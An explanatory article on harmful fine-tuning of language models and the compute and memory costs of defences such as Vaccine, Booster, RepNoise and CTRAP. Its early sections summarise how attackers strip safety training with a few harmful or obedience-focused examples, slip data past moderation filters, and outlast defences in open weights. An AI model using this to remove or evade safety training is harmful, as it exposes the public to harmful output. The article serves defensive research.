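# The compute and memory costs of training language models to resist harmful fine-tuning

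## Harmful fine-tuning, the defences against it and what they cost

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular job. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its customer correspondence. In the usual method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable.

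Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safe. Pre-training teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, including harmful text. To make the model refuse harmful requests, developers then train it on harmful questions paired with safe answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. Researchers call this step safety alignment, or just alignment. Later fine-tuning can remove the refusals because it changes the weights they depend on.

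Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's safety behaviour, whether or not the person doing it intends this. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list nearly forty defences against it in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, which now covers work into 2026. They note that most defences need more computation or memory than ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

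### How a few examples undo safety training

Harmful fine-tuning takes few examples and little money. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful questions with harmful answers. The job cost less than $0.20, and afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat lost most of its safety behaviour after training on at most 100 such examples. By comparison, safety training uses thousands or millions of examples.

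A company could screen the data its customers upload, which stops the crudest attempts. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic and trained the model to put obedience first, and both models again became willing to fulfil almost any harmful request. Screening also misclassifies examples. One moderation classifier that Huang and colleagues tested passed 7.71 per cent of harmful examples and rejected 3.64 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, a customer who uploads 1,000 harmful examples gets about 77 past the filter, far more than the ten that Qi and colleagues used.

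It is less clear whether entirely harmless data does the same damage. Qi and colleagues found that Alpaca and Dolly, two common sets of everyday instructions, weakened safety in both models, though to a lesser extent. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, trained models on clean data for three tasks and saw no real breakdown in safety. The kind of data may explain the difference, since one of their tasks was labelling the sentiment of short texts, whereas Alpaca trains a model to comply with requests of all sorts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, again found that harmless samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. A provider probably shouldn't assume that a model will stay safe just because the customer fine-tuning it means no harm.

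Experiments on Llama2-7B that Huang and colleagues describe partly explain why safety training is so easy to undo. The experiments tracked the model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting a given answer. Harmful fine-tuning raised the loss on safe answers and lowered it on harmful ones, including harmful answers that were not in the training data. So the model was forgetting its refusals while recovering harmful knowledge left over from pre-training. Some defences try to preserve the refusals, and others try to make the harmful knowledge hard to recover. Li and colleagues cite a further explanation from earlier research, that current safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, which would leave an attacker very little to change.

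### Who controls the fine-tuning run, and who pays

In the hosted setting, a company keeps the model on its own servers and fine-tunes it for customers on data they upload. The company chooses the training algorithm and its settings, can screen the data, and can alter the finished model before anyone uses it, so it can put a defence anywhere in the process. It pays for the defence, and some of that expense recurs with every job. It has a reason to pay, because the harmful answers would come from its own servers, and Huang and colleagues argue that it could face serious legal consequences for them.

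In the open-weight setting, a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer controls the safety training before release but nothing afterwards. An attacker chooses the data, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of training steps, and can even modify the architecture. Any protection the developer adds must therefore be in the weights at release. An honest user can add a defence to their own fine-tuning run, using their own compute and memory, but the developer can't make them do it.

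Researchers disagree about whether defending open weights is worth attempting. Huang and colleagues doubt it. They argue that a user who fine-tunes and deploys a model alone has taken over responsibility for its output, and that a user with full control can always train longer until the defence fails. Domenic Rosati and co-authors disagree in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), arguing that a model whose safeguards are easily removed is unsafe however well it behaves beforehand. The argument about responsibility seems weak, since holding users responsible doesn't stop those who want harmful output for their own use, such as writing phishing messages. The argument about control is much harder to answer, and it affects how much a developer should spend on defences.

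OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best-known hosted one. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never used the service from starting, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will not be able to create new jobs either. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere, and Microsoft has extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers of its Foundry platform. However, the 2024 papers used OpenAI's service as their standard case, and their assumptions about who pays for a defence fit OpenAI less and less.

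### The three stages at which a defence can act

The usual way to sort defences is by when they act:

- An alignment-stage defence changes the safety training itself, and the developer applies it once, before anyone else fine-tunes the model.
- A fine-tuning-stage defence changes each customer's run, for instance by mixing safe examples into the data, so its cost recurs with every job.
- A post-fine-tuning defence repairs the model after someone has fine-tuned it, for instance by setting to zero the weights most responsible for harmful answers.

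A developer who releases weights can use only an alignment-stage defence, while a company that hosts fine-tuning can use any of them.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why companies don't usually consider repeating the whole safety training after each fine-tuning job. The safety dataset is typically large, which makes repeating the training for every customer too expensive, and the extra training may weaken the skill the customer paid for. Post-fine-tuning defences are meant to repair the model more cheaply and precisely.

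Some methods span more than one stage. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that first makes the aligned model less responsive to harmful examples, then weights the examples in each customer's run so that harmful ones count for less. A company that adopts it needs extra computing resources once for the first step and again for every run. Combining stages may still be worthwhile, since Li and colleagues found in their own tests that defences confined to one phase rarely hold against attacks from another. Some classifications, including the one in *Surgery* (2026), itself a fine-tuning-stage method, add a pre-training stage, where the developer filters harmful text out of the original training data. The resources this takes are part of building the original model, so they are hard to compare with those the other defences need.

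### Measuring protection

Most experiments report a harmful score and fine-tuning accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe. Fine-tuning accuracy is the percentage of test questions the model gets right on the customer's own task, which shows whether fine-tuning still works with the defence in place. Some papers measure harm differently. Qi and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and these ratings are not directly comparable with harmful scores.

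The Vaccine experiments show how the two numbers change. Vaccine is an alignment-stage defence that disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, so that the model learns to keep refusing when later fine-tuning disturbs them. Huang and colleagues started with Llama2-7B without any safety training and aligned one copy with ordinary SFT and another with Vaccine. They then fine-tuned both on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, with different shares of harmful data mixed in. All figures are percentages.

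| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 1 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Accuracy hardly changes as the harmful share grows, so a provider that monitors only task performance will not notice the attack. Nearly half of the SFT model's answers are unsafe even when the customer's data is clean, so the researchers started with a model much less safe than a commercial chat model. Scores like these are useful mainly for comparing methods within one experiment. The benefit shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 9.8 points at a 5 per cent harmful share to 3.4 points at 20 per cent. The test used 500 prompts, so a score near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about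 two points, and chance could account for a good part of the 3.4-point gap.

A low score in one experiment is also not the whole of what a defender wants. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions:

- Resistance comes in a strong and a weak form. Under strong resistance the model never exceeds a level of harmfulness that the defender has fixed, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance it takes at least a certain number of training steps to get there, ideally more than the attacker can afford.
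- Stability means that the defended model performs about as well as before on harmless tasks.
- Generalisation means that the defence holds against harmful data the defender never had.
- Trainability means that the model still learns new harmless tasks at roughly the normal speed. The paper treats this one as optional, but warns that without it ordinary users would have good reason to strip the defence out.

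Weak resistance is the realistic aim for most budgets. It also lets us compare the computation the defender uses once with the extra computation every attacker then needs.

### Measuring cost

Running time is the time from the start of a training run to its end. Papers often give it as seconds per step, where a step is one update of the weights. GPU-hours are the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, the processors that do the training, so four GPUs working for three hours make twelve GPU-hours. Cloud companies rent GPUs by the hour, so GPU-hours convert most directly into money. Peak memory is the most GPU memory that a run uses at any moment. The baseline for all of these measures is ordinary SFT on the same model, data and hardware.

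The training method LoRA (low-rank adaptation) affects all of these figures. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead, so it needs far less memory than full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The Vaccine measurements, like those for many later defences, come from LoRA runs.

Vaccine runs each batch of data through the model twice, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary SFT. On an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, Huang and colleagues measured 0.37 seconds per step for SFT on Llama2-7B and 0.73 seconds for Vaccine. Over 10,000 steps, SFT would take about one GPU-hour and Vaccine about two. Peak memory was 38.45 GB for SFT and 38.57 GB for Vaccine, so the hardware required is practically the same. Huang and colleagues call the overhead tolerable because a provider aligns a model once for all its customers.

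Memory is a stricter limit than time. A run that takes twice as long still finishes, but one that needs more memory than the GPU has cannot start or fails within its first few steps, because the GPU must hold the weights and the intermediate results of training at the same time. The Vaccine run that fits comfortably on an A100 would not fit on an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB, and neither would the SFT run it is compared with. The owner of such a card has to find a larger one, split the work across several, or change the method.

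Choosing a defence on a fixed budget requires separate figures for time and memory, as well as a measure of how much protection it gives. A defence that doubles training time but adds almost no memory suits a small laboratory that has one adequate card and can wait. The same laboratory may be unable to run a defence that adds little time but needs 50 per cent more memory, however well it works. Vaccine, which doubles training time, lowered the harmful score by 7 points, to 48.2, when 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

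## Estimating the memory and time of ordinary fine-tuning

A defence that doubles training time adds as many GPU-hours as ordinary SFT takes, so the first step is to estimate the resources ordinary SFT needs. Two short calculations give rough figures for memory and time, and a trial run of a few minutes then shows how far off they are. The example here is full-parameter fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, about the size of Llama2-7B.

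### Weights, gradients and optimiser state

Training fills GPU memory with four main things:

- the weights themselves;
- the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs;
- the optimiser state, the running averages that an optimiser such as Adam keeps for every trained parameter;
- the activations, intermediate results of the forward computation that the GPU stores because the backward computation needs them.

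The first three depend only on the number of parameters and how many bytes each number takes. Most training today uses mixed precision, in which the GPU computes with 16-bit (2-byte) numbers but the optimiser works in 32 bits. A single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight, so the optimiser applies updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Adam also stores two 32-bit averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter.

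| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of squared gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 112 GB |

So a model whose weights take up 14 GB needs eight times that to train, before it has processed a single example. (Tools that count in GiB, units of 1,024³ bytes, show 112 GB as about 104.)

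Yang and Wen (2026) still use this sum in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, and put an 8-billion-parameter model at more than 128 GB. Some training software divides the bytes differently. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 16, but by counting 4 bytes for the weights, the gradients and each of the two averages. *ChunkFT* (2026) gives 18 because it assumes 32-bit gradients alongside both copies of the weights, which would bring the 7-billion-parameter model to 126 GB.

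Either figure exceeds the memory of an 80 GB A100. Adding a second GPU doesn't help by itself, because in the simplest kind of multi-GPU training every GPU holds a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimiser state and processes different examples. The software has to split these between the GPUs. With the splitting method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, a 7.5-billion-parameter model needs 30 GB on each of four GPUs instead of 120 GB on each. The Vaccine runs fitted on one GPU because LoRA needs gradients and optimiser state only for the matrices it adds.

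### Activations

Activations can take more memory than the weights, gradients and optimiser state combined. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it on 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens at once takes about 60 GB for activations and 24 GB for the rest.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out a formula by going through a transformer layer and adding up every result the backward computation needs. In bytes, one layer stores

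s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

where s is the sequence length in tokens, b the number of sequences processed at once, h the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and a the number of attention heads. The total is this multiplied by the number of layers, L. The second term in the brackets comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, so that part of the memory grows with the square of the sequence length.

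Llama2-7B has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and 32 attention heads. One sequence of 1,024 tokens would need about 10 GB, and one of 2,048 tokens about 31 GB. FlashAttention and similar software avoid storing the comparisons between tokens. This removes the second term and leaves 34 × s × b × h × L, which is about 4.6 GB for the shorter sequence and 9.1 GB for the longer one. Memory then grows in proportion to the sequence length, the batch size and the number of layers. These figures are rough because Llama's layers differ a little from the ones in the derivation.

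At 9.1 GB per sequence, activations add little to the 112 GB at a batch size of one but more than double the total at a batch size of 13. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern, with optimiser state taking a large share of memory at small batch sizes and activations taking nearly all of it at large ones.

Activations are also the part that is easiest to change. Once somebody has picked the model, the optimiser and the training method, the other three are fixed, whereas batch size and maximum length are two lines in a configuration file. A smaller batch needn't make the run much longer. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, timed Qwen3 models at batch sizes from 8 to 64 and found that the time for one pass over the dataset changed by only about 10 per cent. Peak memory rose up to a batch of 32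 and then levelled off, because at 64 the software processed the batch in two halves and added up the gradients. (Software can also recompute activations or move them off the GPU, at some cost in time.)

Shortening the sequences can make a run fit in GPU memory. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model with LoRA-type adapters needed about 16 GiB to train on two sequences of 384 tokens, which fitted on a 20 GB GPU. At 2,048 tokens, it ran out of memory in every configuration.

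For recent models, the estimate needs one more term to cover the scores the model produces for every vocabulary entry at each position. At 4 bytes per score, these take 4 × s × b × v bytes for a vocabulary of v entries. Korthikanti and colleagues could ignore this term because their vocabulary had 51,200 entries and their models stored far larger activations elsewhere. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 entries, so a single 1,024-token sequence produces about 525 MB of scores. Yang and Wen warn that the scores can take more memory than all the earlier activations combined. This is plausible when the software recomputes most activations and stores only the layer inputs, which take about 270 MB in total for Llama-3.1-8B.

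### Why the measured peak is higher

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured a peak of 175 GiB (188 GB) when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a standard optimiser. The rule of 16 bytes per parameter accounts for 128 GB of that. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on military documents with the weights, gradients and optimiser state split between two B200 GPUs. Memory use peaked at about 142 GB per GPU, and the 16-byte rule accounts for less than half of that, about 64 GB.

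Activations explain much, but not all, of the difference. Training software also creates temporary buffers, for instance to combine gradients from several GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that one 32-bit buffer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB. Fragmentation is harder to predict. As the software stores and deletes data, free memory breaks into small pieces, and a request for a large block fails if no single piece is big enough. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with more than 30 per cent of it still free.

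Automatic memory estimators aren't always accurate. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (2026) tested one called FakeTensor on 2,030 model configurations and found that it consistently underestimated peak memory because it left out buffers, optimiser state and memory that the software reserves without using. *L1RA* (2025) describes a more careful estimator that includes the vocabulary scores and the loss calculation, and its predictions for Mistral 7B were off by about 200 MB on average.

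### From tokens to GPU-hours

The time estimate starts from the number of arithmetic operations. In the forward computation each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The backward computation has to work out two sets of gradients: one for the weights, so that the optimiser can update them, and one for each layer's inputs, so that the layer before it can compute its own. Each set takes about as much work as the forward computation, which adds 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the resulting total of 6N operations per token, and it is still the usual rule. (LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which brings the total down to roughly 4N.)

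The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention. *CWM* (2025) puts this at 6 × s × h × L operations per token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this adds about 4 per cent to the operation count at a sequence length of 2,048 tokens and about 31 per cent at 16,384. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the time and memory estimates need separate values of N. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, so the time estimate should use 22 billion, but full-parameter training still has to store all 235 billion, at 16 bytes each.

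To turn operations into time, divide by the speed of the GPU. Manufacturers publish a peak speed, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a run achieves on these 6N operations:

GPU-hours = (6 × N × tokens) / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Suppose a company has 20,000 training examples that average 500 tokens, including the prompt, and trains on them three times. At 42 billion operations per token, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations to process these 30 million tokens. At 16-bit precision, the A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and the H100 has a peak of 989 trillion.

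| Utilisation | GPU-hours on A100s | GPU-hours on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 per cent | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 per cent | 11.2 | 3.5 |

The run needs several of these GPUs for memory anyway, and four H100s at 20 per cent utilisation would finish it in a little under half an hour.

### Where the time estimate goes wrong

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula, and the best-known figures for it are too high for fine-tuning. They come from very large models trained on carefully tuned clusters. Korthikanti and colleagues reached 41.5 to 56.3 per cent on A100s, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 on H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 19 to 21 per cent for further pre-training of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent on the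 newer B300, or 18 per cent when the average includes the slow steps after each restart.

For fine-tuning itself, O'Neill and colleagues measured only single-digit to low-teens per cent on H200s. They attribute this partly to long sequences and partly to their settings, which split even a 0.6-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs. Other fine-tuning runs could well do better, but 10 to 20 per cent is a safer first guess than 40.

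In the SALUTE run, Park and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on about 117 million tokens, which took about four GPU-hours. By the 6N rule, that is 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 390 trillion per second on each GPU, roughly 17 per cent of a B200's peak. Assuming 40 per cent of peak would have given an estimate of 1.7 GPU-hours instead of four.

Counting the wrong tokens can cause a larger error than a bad guess at utilisation. SFT usually trains the model only on the answers, but the GPU must also process the prompts. In one customer-support dataset that O'Neill and colleagues used, each example had about 5,500 input tokens and 167 answer tokens, so an estimate based on the answers alone would be more than 30 times too low.

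Short examples cause the opposite problem, because a GPU processes a batch as a rectangular block and the software pads short sequences with filler, which takes as much computation as text. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reports a median example length of 262 tokens in the Tülu 3 mixture for OLMo models, a public instruction dataset. If the software padded every example to 2,048 tokens, 87 per cent of the computation on the median example would go to filler. Padding only to the longest example in each batch wastes less, and packing several short examples into one sequence wastes very little. The formula should use the number of positions the GPU processes, including filler.

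A GPU's published peak speed can also be higher than ordinary training can reach. NVIDIA's headline figure for some products assumes sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero, and the peak for ordinary training is half that. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) makes this correction for the GB200 and gets 2,500 trillion operations per second per GPU. Even the corrected peak may not be achievable. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that an L40S reached about 270 trillion operations per second on a large matrix multiplication, compared with an advertised 362 trillion.

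### Checking the estimate with a short trial run

A trial of perhaps a hundred steps answers most of these questions. It should use the same GPUs, software, precision, batch size and maximum length as the full run.

1. Test memory with the longest examples. In the Tülu mixture only 1 per cent of examples exceed 1,643 tokens, so a few random batches may contain none, and the full run could then fail hours later. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* describes a test that padded every example to the 2,048-token limit. On an A100, a 1-billion-parameter model with LoRA ran with a batch of 4 and ran out of memory with a batch of 8.
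2. Record peak memory after each of several steps. PyTorch, the most common training library, creates Adam's averages only at the first update, so the first step can understate the peak. PyTorch reports both the memory that holds data and the larger amount it has reserved from the GPU, and a wide gap between them can be a sign of fragmentation. NVIDIA's monitoring library gives the total for the whole card. *xMem* (2025) describes sampling that total every millisecond, which catches brief peaks.
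3. Measure time with ordinary, randomly chosen batches. Skip the first steps, which are slower, switch off evaluation and saving, and divide the remaining time by the number of steps. When O'Neill and colleagues timed whole runs instead, start-up and the final evaluation inflated the training time by about 30 per cent. Their time per step varied by only about 0.3 per cent between repeats.
4. Repeat the measurement if other jobs share the machine. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* uses the median of three repetitions.
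5. Multiply the seconds per step by the number of steps and the number of GPUs, and divide by 3,600. Then add back start-up, evaluation and saving, since the GPUs are occupied during those as well.

For the company with 20,000 examples, a batch of 32 means 1,875 steps over three passes through the data. On four H100s at 20 per cent utilisation, each step should take about 0.85 seconds. If steps take 1.7 seconds in the trial, either utilisation is 10 per cent or the GPUs are processing twice as many positions as expected. It is worth finding out which before starting the full run, because packing helps only if the cause is padding. The company can then repeat the trial with a defence switched on and everything else unchanged. The difference between the two trials is the extra time and memory the defence needs on the company's hardware.

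## Counting the extra work a defence adds to each training step

Reading a defence's algorithm gives a usable estimate of its running time before anyone has installed the defence and got it working well enough to measure. Ordinary SFT computes one gradient per weight update, using one forward and one backward computation on a batch of data. Alignment-stage defences need more gradients, on other data or at slightly altered weights, and each usually requires its own forward and backward computation. Multiplying the SFT time by the number of gradients per update gives a first estimate of the defence's running time.

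Running three passes one after another doesn't take three times the activation memory, because the software frees each pass's activations before the next one starts. The extra memory holds whatever must be kept between passes, such as a stored gradient or a copy of the weights.

### Vaccine

Write f(w, ε) for the loss on safe answers when the model has weights w and Vaccine adds a disturbance ε to the outputs of the attention layers. The training looks for the weights with the lowest loss under the worst disturbance of limited size ρ:

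minimise over w [ maximum over ε of f(w, ε) ], where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact worst disturbance would take a search at every step. Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line around the current representations, and then the worst disturbance simply points along the gradient. One update has four steps:

1. Run a pass on a batch of safe examples and record the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention layer's output.
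2. Scale these gradients so that their combined length is ρ. The result is the disturbance.
3. Run the same batch again with the disturbance added, and compute the gradient for the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient.

Each training step takes two passes, which agrees with the doubled time per step that Huang and colleagues measured. Between the passes, the software has to keep the disturbance in memory, and the disturbance contains as many numbers as the layer outputs. For five sequences of 100 tokens, at 2 bytes per number, that takes 5 × 100 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes, or about 130 MB. This is close to the measured increase of 0.12 GB with a batch of five.

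These runs used LoRA. With full-parameter fine-tuning, the ratio could be a little lower, because step 1 needs gradients for the layer outputs but not for the weights. Under the rule of 6N operations per token, a careful implementation could skip 2N operations in that pass. An update would then take 10N operations per token, about 1.7 times the 6N that SFT takes. LoRA skips nearly all the weight gradients in every pass anyway, so its ratio stays at two.

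### Booster

Vaccine uses only safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also use harmful ones, and simulate a small piece of the attack during safety training. Write f(w) for the loss on safe answers and h(w) for the loss on harmful answers, so that a low h means the model readily produces harmful text. Let g be the gradient of h at the current weights. Booster minimises

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α g/‖g‖) ]

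The expression w − α g/‖g‖ gives the weights after one harmful training step of length α. The term in square brackets is therefore how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises the drop. This penalty is meant to slow down harmful training.

The penalty is awkward to differentiate. The position of the moved weights depends on g, which is already a derivative, so the exact gradient contains second derivatives of the harmful loss. The matrix of these, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of trained parameters. Even for LoRA adapters with 25 million parameters it would have about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries, some 2,500 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Software can work with a Hessian without writing it out, but this takes further backward computation and keeps more intermediate results in memory. Huang and colleagues borrow a shortcut from meta-learning, the study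 of models that adapt quickly to new tasks. They treat the shift from w to the moved weights, w′, as if it were constant, and the second derivatives drop out:

update direction = ∇f(w) + λ [ ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) ]

The error in this approximation grows with α, so it is safest for short simulated steps. One update now needs only ordinary gradients:

1. Run a pass on a batch of safe examples to get ∇f(w).
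2. Run a pass on a batch of harmful examples to get ∇h(w).
3. Move the weights a distance α in the direction that lowers the harmful loss.
4. Run the same harmful batch again at the moved weights to get ∇h(w′).
5. Restore the original weights, combine the three gradients and update.

Each training step takes three passes. The software must keep the harmful gradient so that it can restore the weights, along with any gradients it has not yet combined. A careful implementation needs only two buffers, one for the harmful gradient and one for the weighted sum, which it updates as each pass finishes.

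In the paper, the effect of the penalty shows in the harmful loss after 10,000 updates, which was 3.92 for the model aligned with SFT and 1.74 for the one aligned with Booster. An attacker therefore starts closer to harmful answers with Booster, but the loss falls more slowly from there.

### RepNoise and the measured costs

RepNoise, a defence from Domenic Rosati and co-authors, also trains on harmful examples, but it aims to remove harmful information from the model's internal representations rather than slow the attack down. Huang and colleagues describe it as adding a penalty that pushes the representations of harmful text towards random Gaussian noise. If the representations no longer carry the harmful information, later training should have trouble recovering it. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how far apart two sets of samples are. Computing it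 requires the representations as well as the loss at the end of the model.

Huang and colleagues timed these defences in 2024 on Llama2-7B with rank-32 LoRA adapters. They aligned the model on 5,000 safe examples in batches of 10 for 20 passes, a total of 10,000 updates. The last column gives the harmful score after an attack that fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and 900 from a sentiment task.

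| Method | Alignment time (hours) | Relative to SFT | Peak memory (GB) | Increase over SFT (GB) | Harmful score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.54 | 1.00 | 49.33 | – | 33.7 |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 1.96 | 50.52 | 1.19 | 28.3 |
| Booster | 1.86 | 3.44 | 57.86 | 8.53 | 8.3 |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | 4.98 | 72.47 | 23.14 | 32.1 |

Fine-tuning afterwards took 0.10 hours and used 40.01 GB of memory, whichever of the four methods had aligned the model. Huang and colleagues also tested Lisa, a defence applied during fine-tuning. With Lisa, alignment still took 0.54 hours and used 49.33 GB, but fine-tuning memory rose to 45.35 GB.

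Each RepNoise update took about as long as five SFT passes and needed nearly 50% more memory than SFT, yet RepNoise lowered the harmful score by only 1.6 points. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in an attack on Llama2-7B with 500 purely harmful examples. RepNoise held the harmful score down at first, but after about 400 steps the model was roughly as harmful as an undefended one. The number of passes doesn't measure how well a defence works, and the slowest method in this table was among the least useful.

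The hours in the table are small because the safety dataset is small. With 500,000 examples and the same 20 rounds of training, SFT would take 54 hours and Booster 186. The ratio between the two times is more useful than the hours themselves for estimating training time in another project.

The ratio also leaves out tuning. Booster worked well with λ = 5 and α = 0.1, but raising α to 0.5 increased the harmful score to 72.4, and raising λ to 100 increased it to 77.2, both far worse than having no defence. A developer using a new model or dataset would have to search for safe values. Trying five settings would take five alignment runs, or 9.3 hours instead of 1.86, plus a test attack on each resulting model. Huang and colleagues chose Vaccine's ρ this way, from five candidates.

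A smaller harmful dataset doesn't reduce the compute needed for each training step. Booster reached a harmful score of 5.1 with only 50 harmful examples for its simulated steps, although with 20 the defence failed and the score was 54. Fifty examples are easier to collect than 5,000, but every update still puts a full harmful batch through the model twice.

### Defences that add to the simulated step

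Vaccine and Booster alter different parts of the computation, so one update can include both. The combined objective keeps Booster's penalty and replaces the ordinary loss on safe answers with Vaccine's loss under the worst disturbance. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, carry out an update in this order:

1. Compute the harmful gradient at the current weights.
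2. Move the weights, compute the harmful gradient again and restore the weights.
3. Run a pass on safe examples to find the disturbance.
4. Run the same safe examples with the disturbance, then combine the resulting gradient with the two harmful ones.

Combining Vaccine with Booster takes about four passes per step. Neither Akram and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report a running time for the combination, but it can be estimated from Booster's table. Vaccine's additional pass took 0.52 hours over 10,000 updates, and adding that to Booster's 1.86 hours gives about 2.4 hours, or 4.4 times the running time of SFT.

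It isn't clear that the fourth pass is worth the extra compute. In a test with 500 alignment examples, Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the average harmful score from 45.1 to 41.2 and task accuracy from 94.1 to 93.4 per cent. Akram and colleagues found that a model trained with the combination scored better on OpenAI's moderation tool than one trained with Booster alone (0.315 against 0.401, where lower is safer), but refused two out of ten prompts rather than five. When they repeated the combined run with identical settings, the model refused four. They acknowledge that ten prompts are too few to settle the matter.

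CTRAP uses the simulated attack for another purpose. Instead of slowing harmful training down, it tries to make such training ruin the model. Yi and colleagues define a collapse loss, c(w), which is low when the model predicts one fixed token at every position, whatever the text before it. In their example the token is the word "error". They then minimise

f(w) + λ c(w − αg)

where g is again the gradient of the harmful loss. Minimising c at the moved weights, and not at the current ones, means that the model should work normally until somebody trains it on harmful data. One update needs the gradient of f on the alignment data, the gradient g on a harmful batch, and the gradient of c at the moved weights on a batch of general conversation. The count is again three, and as with Booster the software has to keep a harmful gradient while it works at the moved weights.

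Yi and colleagues measured CTRAP at 2.8 times the running time of SFT, with 6.72 GB of additional memory. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their discussion of overhead does not specify which one these figures describe. They also report that memory multiplied by running time was 3.5 times that of SFT. Dividing 3.5 by 2.8 suggests that memory rose by a quarter, which would put the SFT run at about 27 GB. That is far below the 49.33 GB baseline in Booster's table, though both groups used rank-32 adapters and batches of 10. They may have measured memory differently, perhaps one reporting average use and the other peak use, so adding 6.72 GB to Booster's baseline would not reliably give CTRAP's peak.

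CTRAP uses about the same number of passes as Booster but protected Llama2-7B much better against purely harmful data, with an average harmful score of 10.4 compared with Booster's 25.2. When the attacker mixed harmful examples into a harmless dataset, the two were about equal, at 3.6 and 3.1. A provider that worries mainly about mixed datasets would therefore gain little by switching from Booster to CTRAP.

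The alignment stage of *Antibody* starts from Booster's penalty and adds a term for refusals:

f(w) + λₜ [ h(w) − h(w′) ] + λᵣ r(w′)

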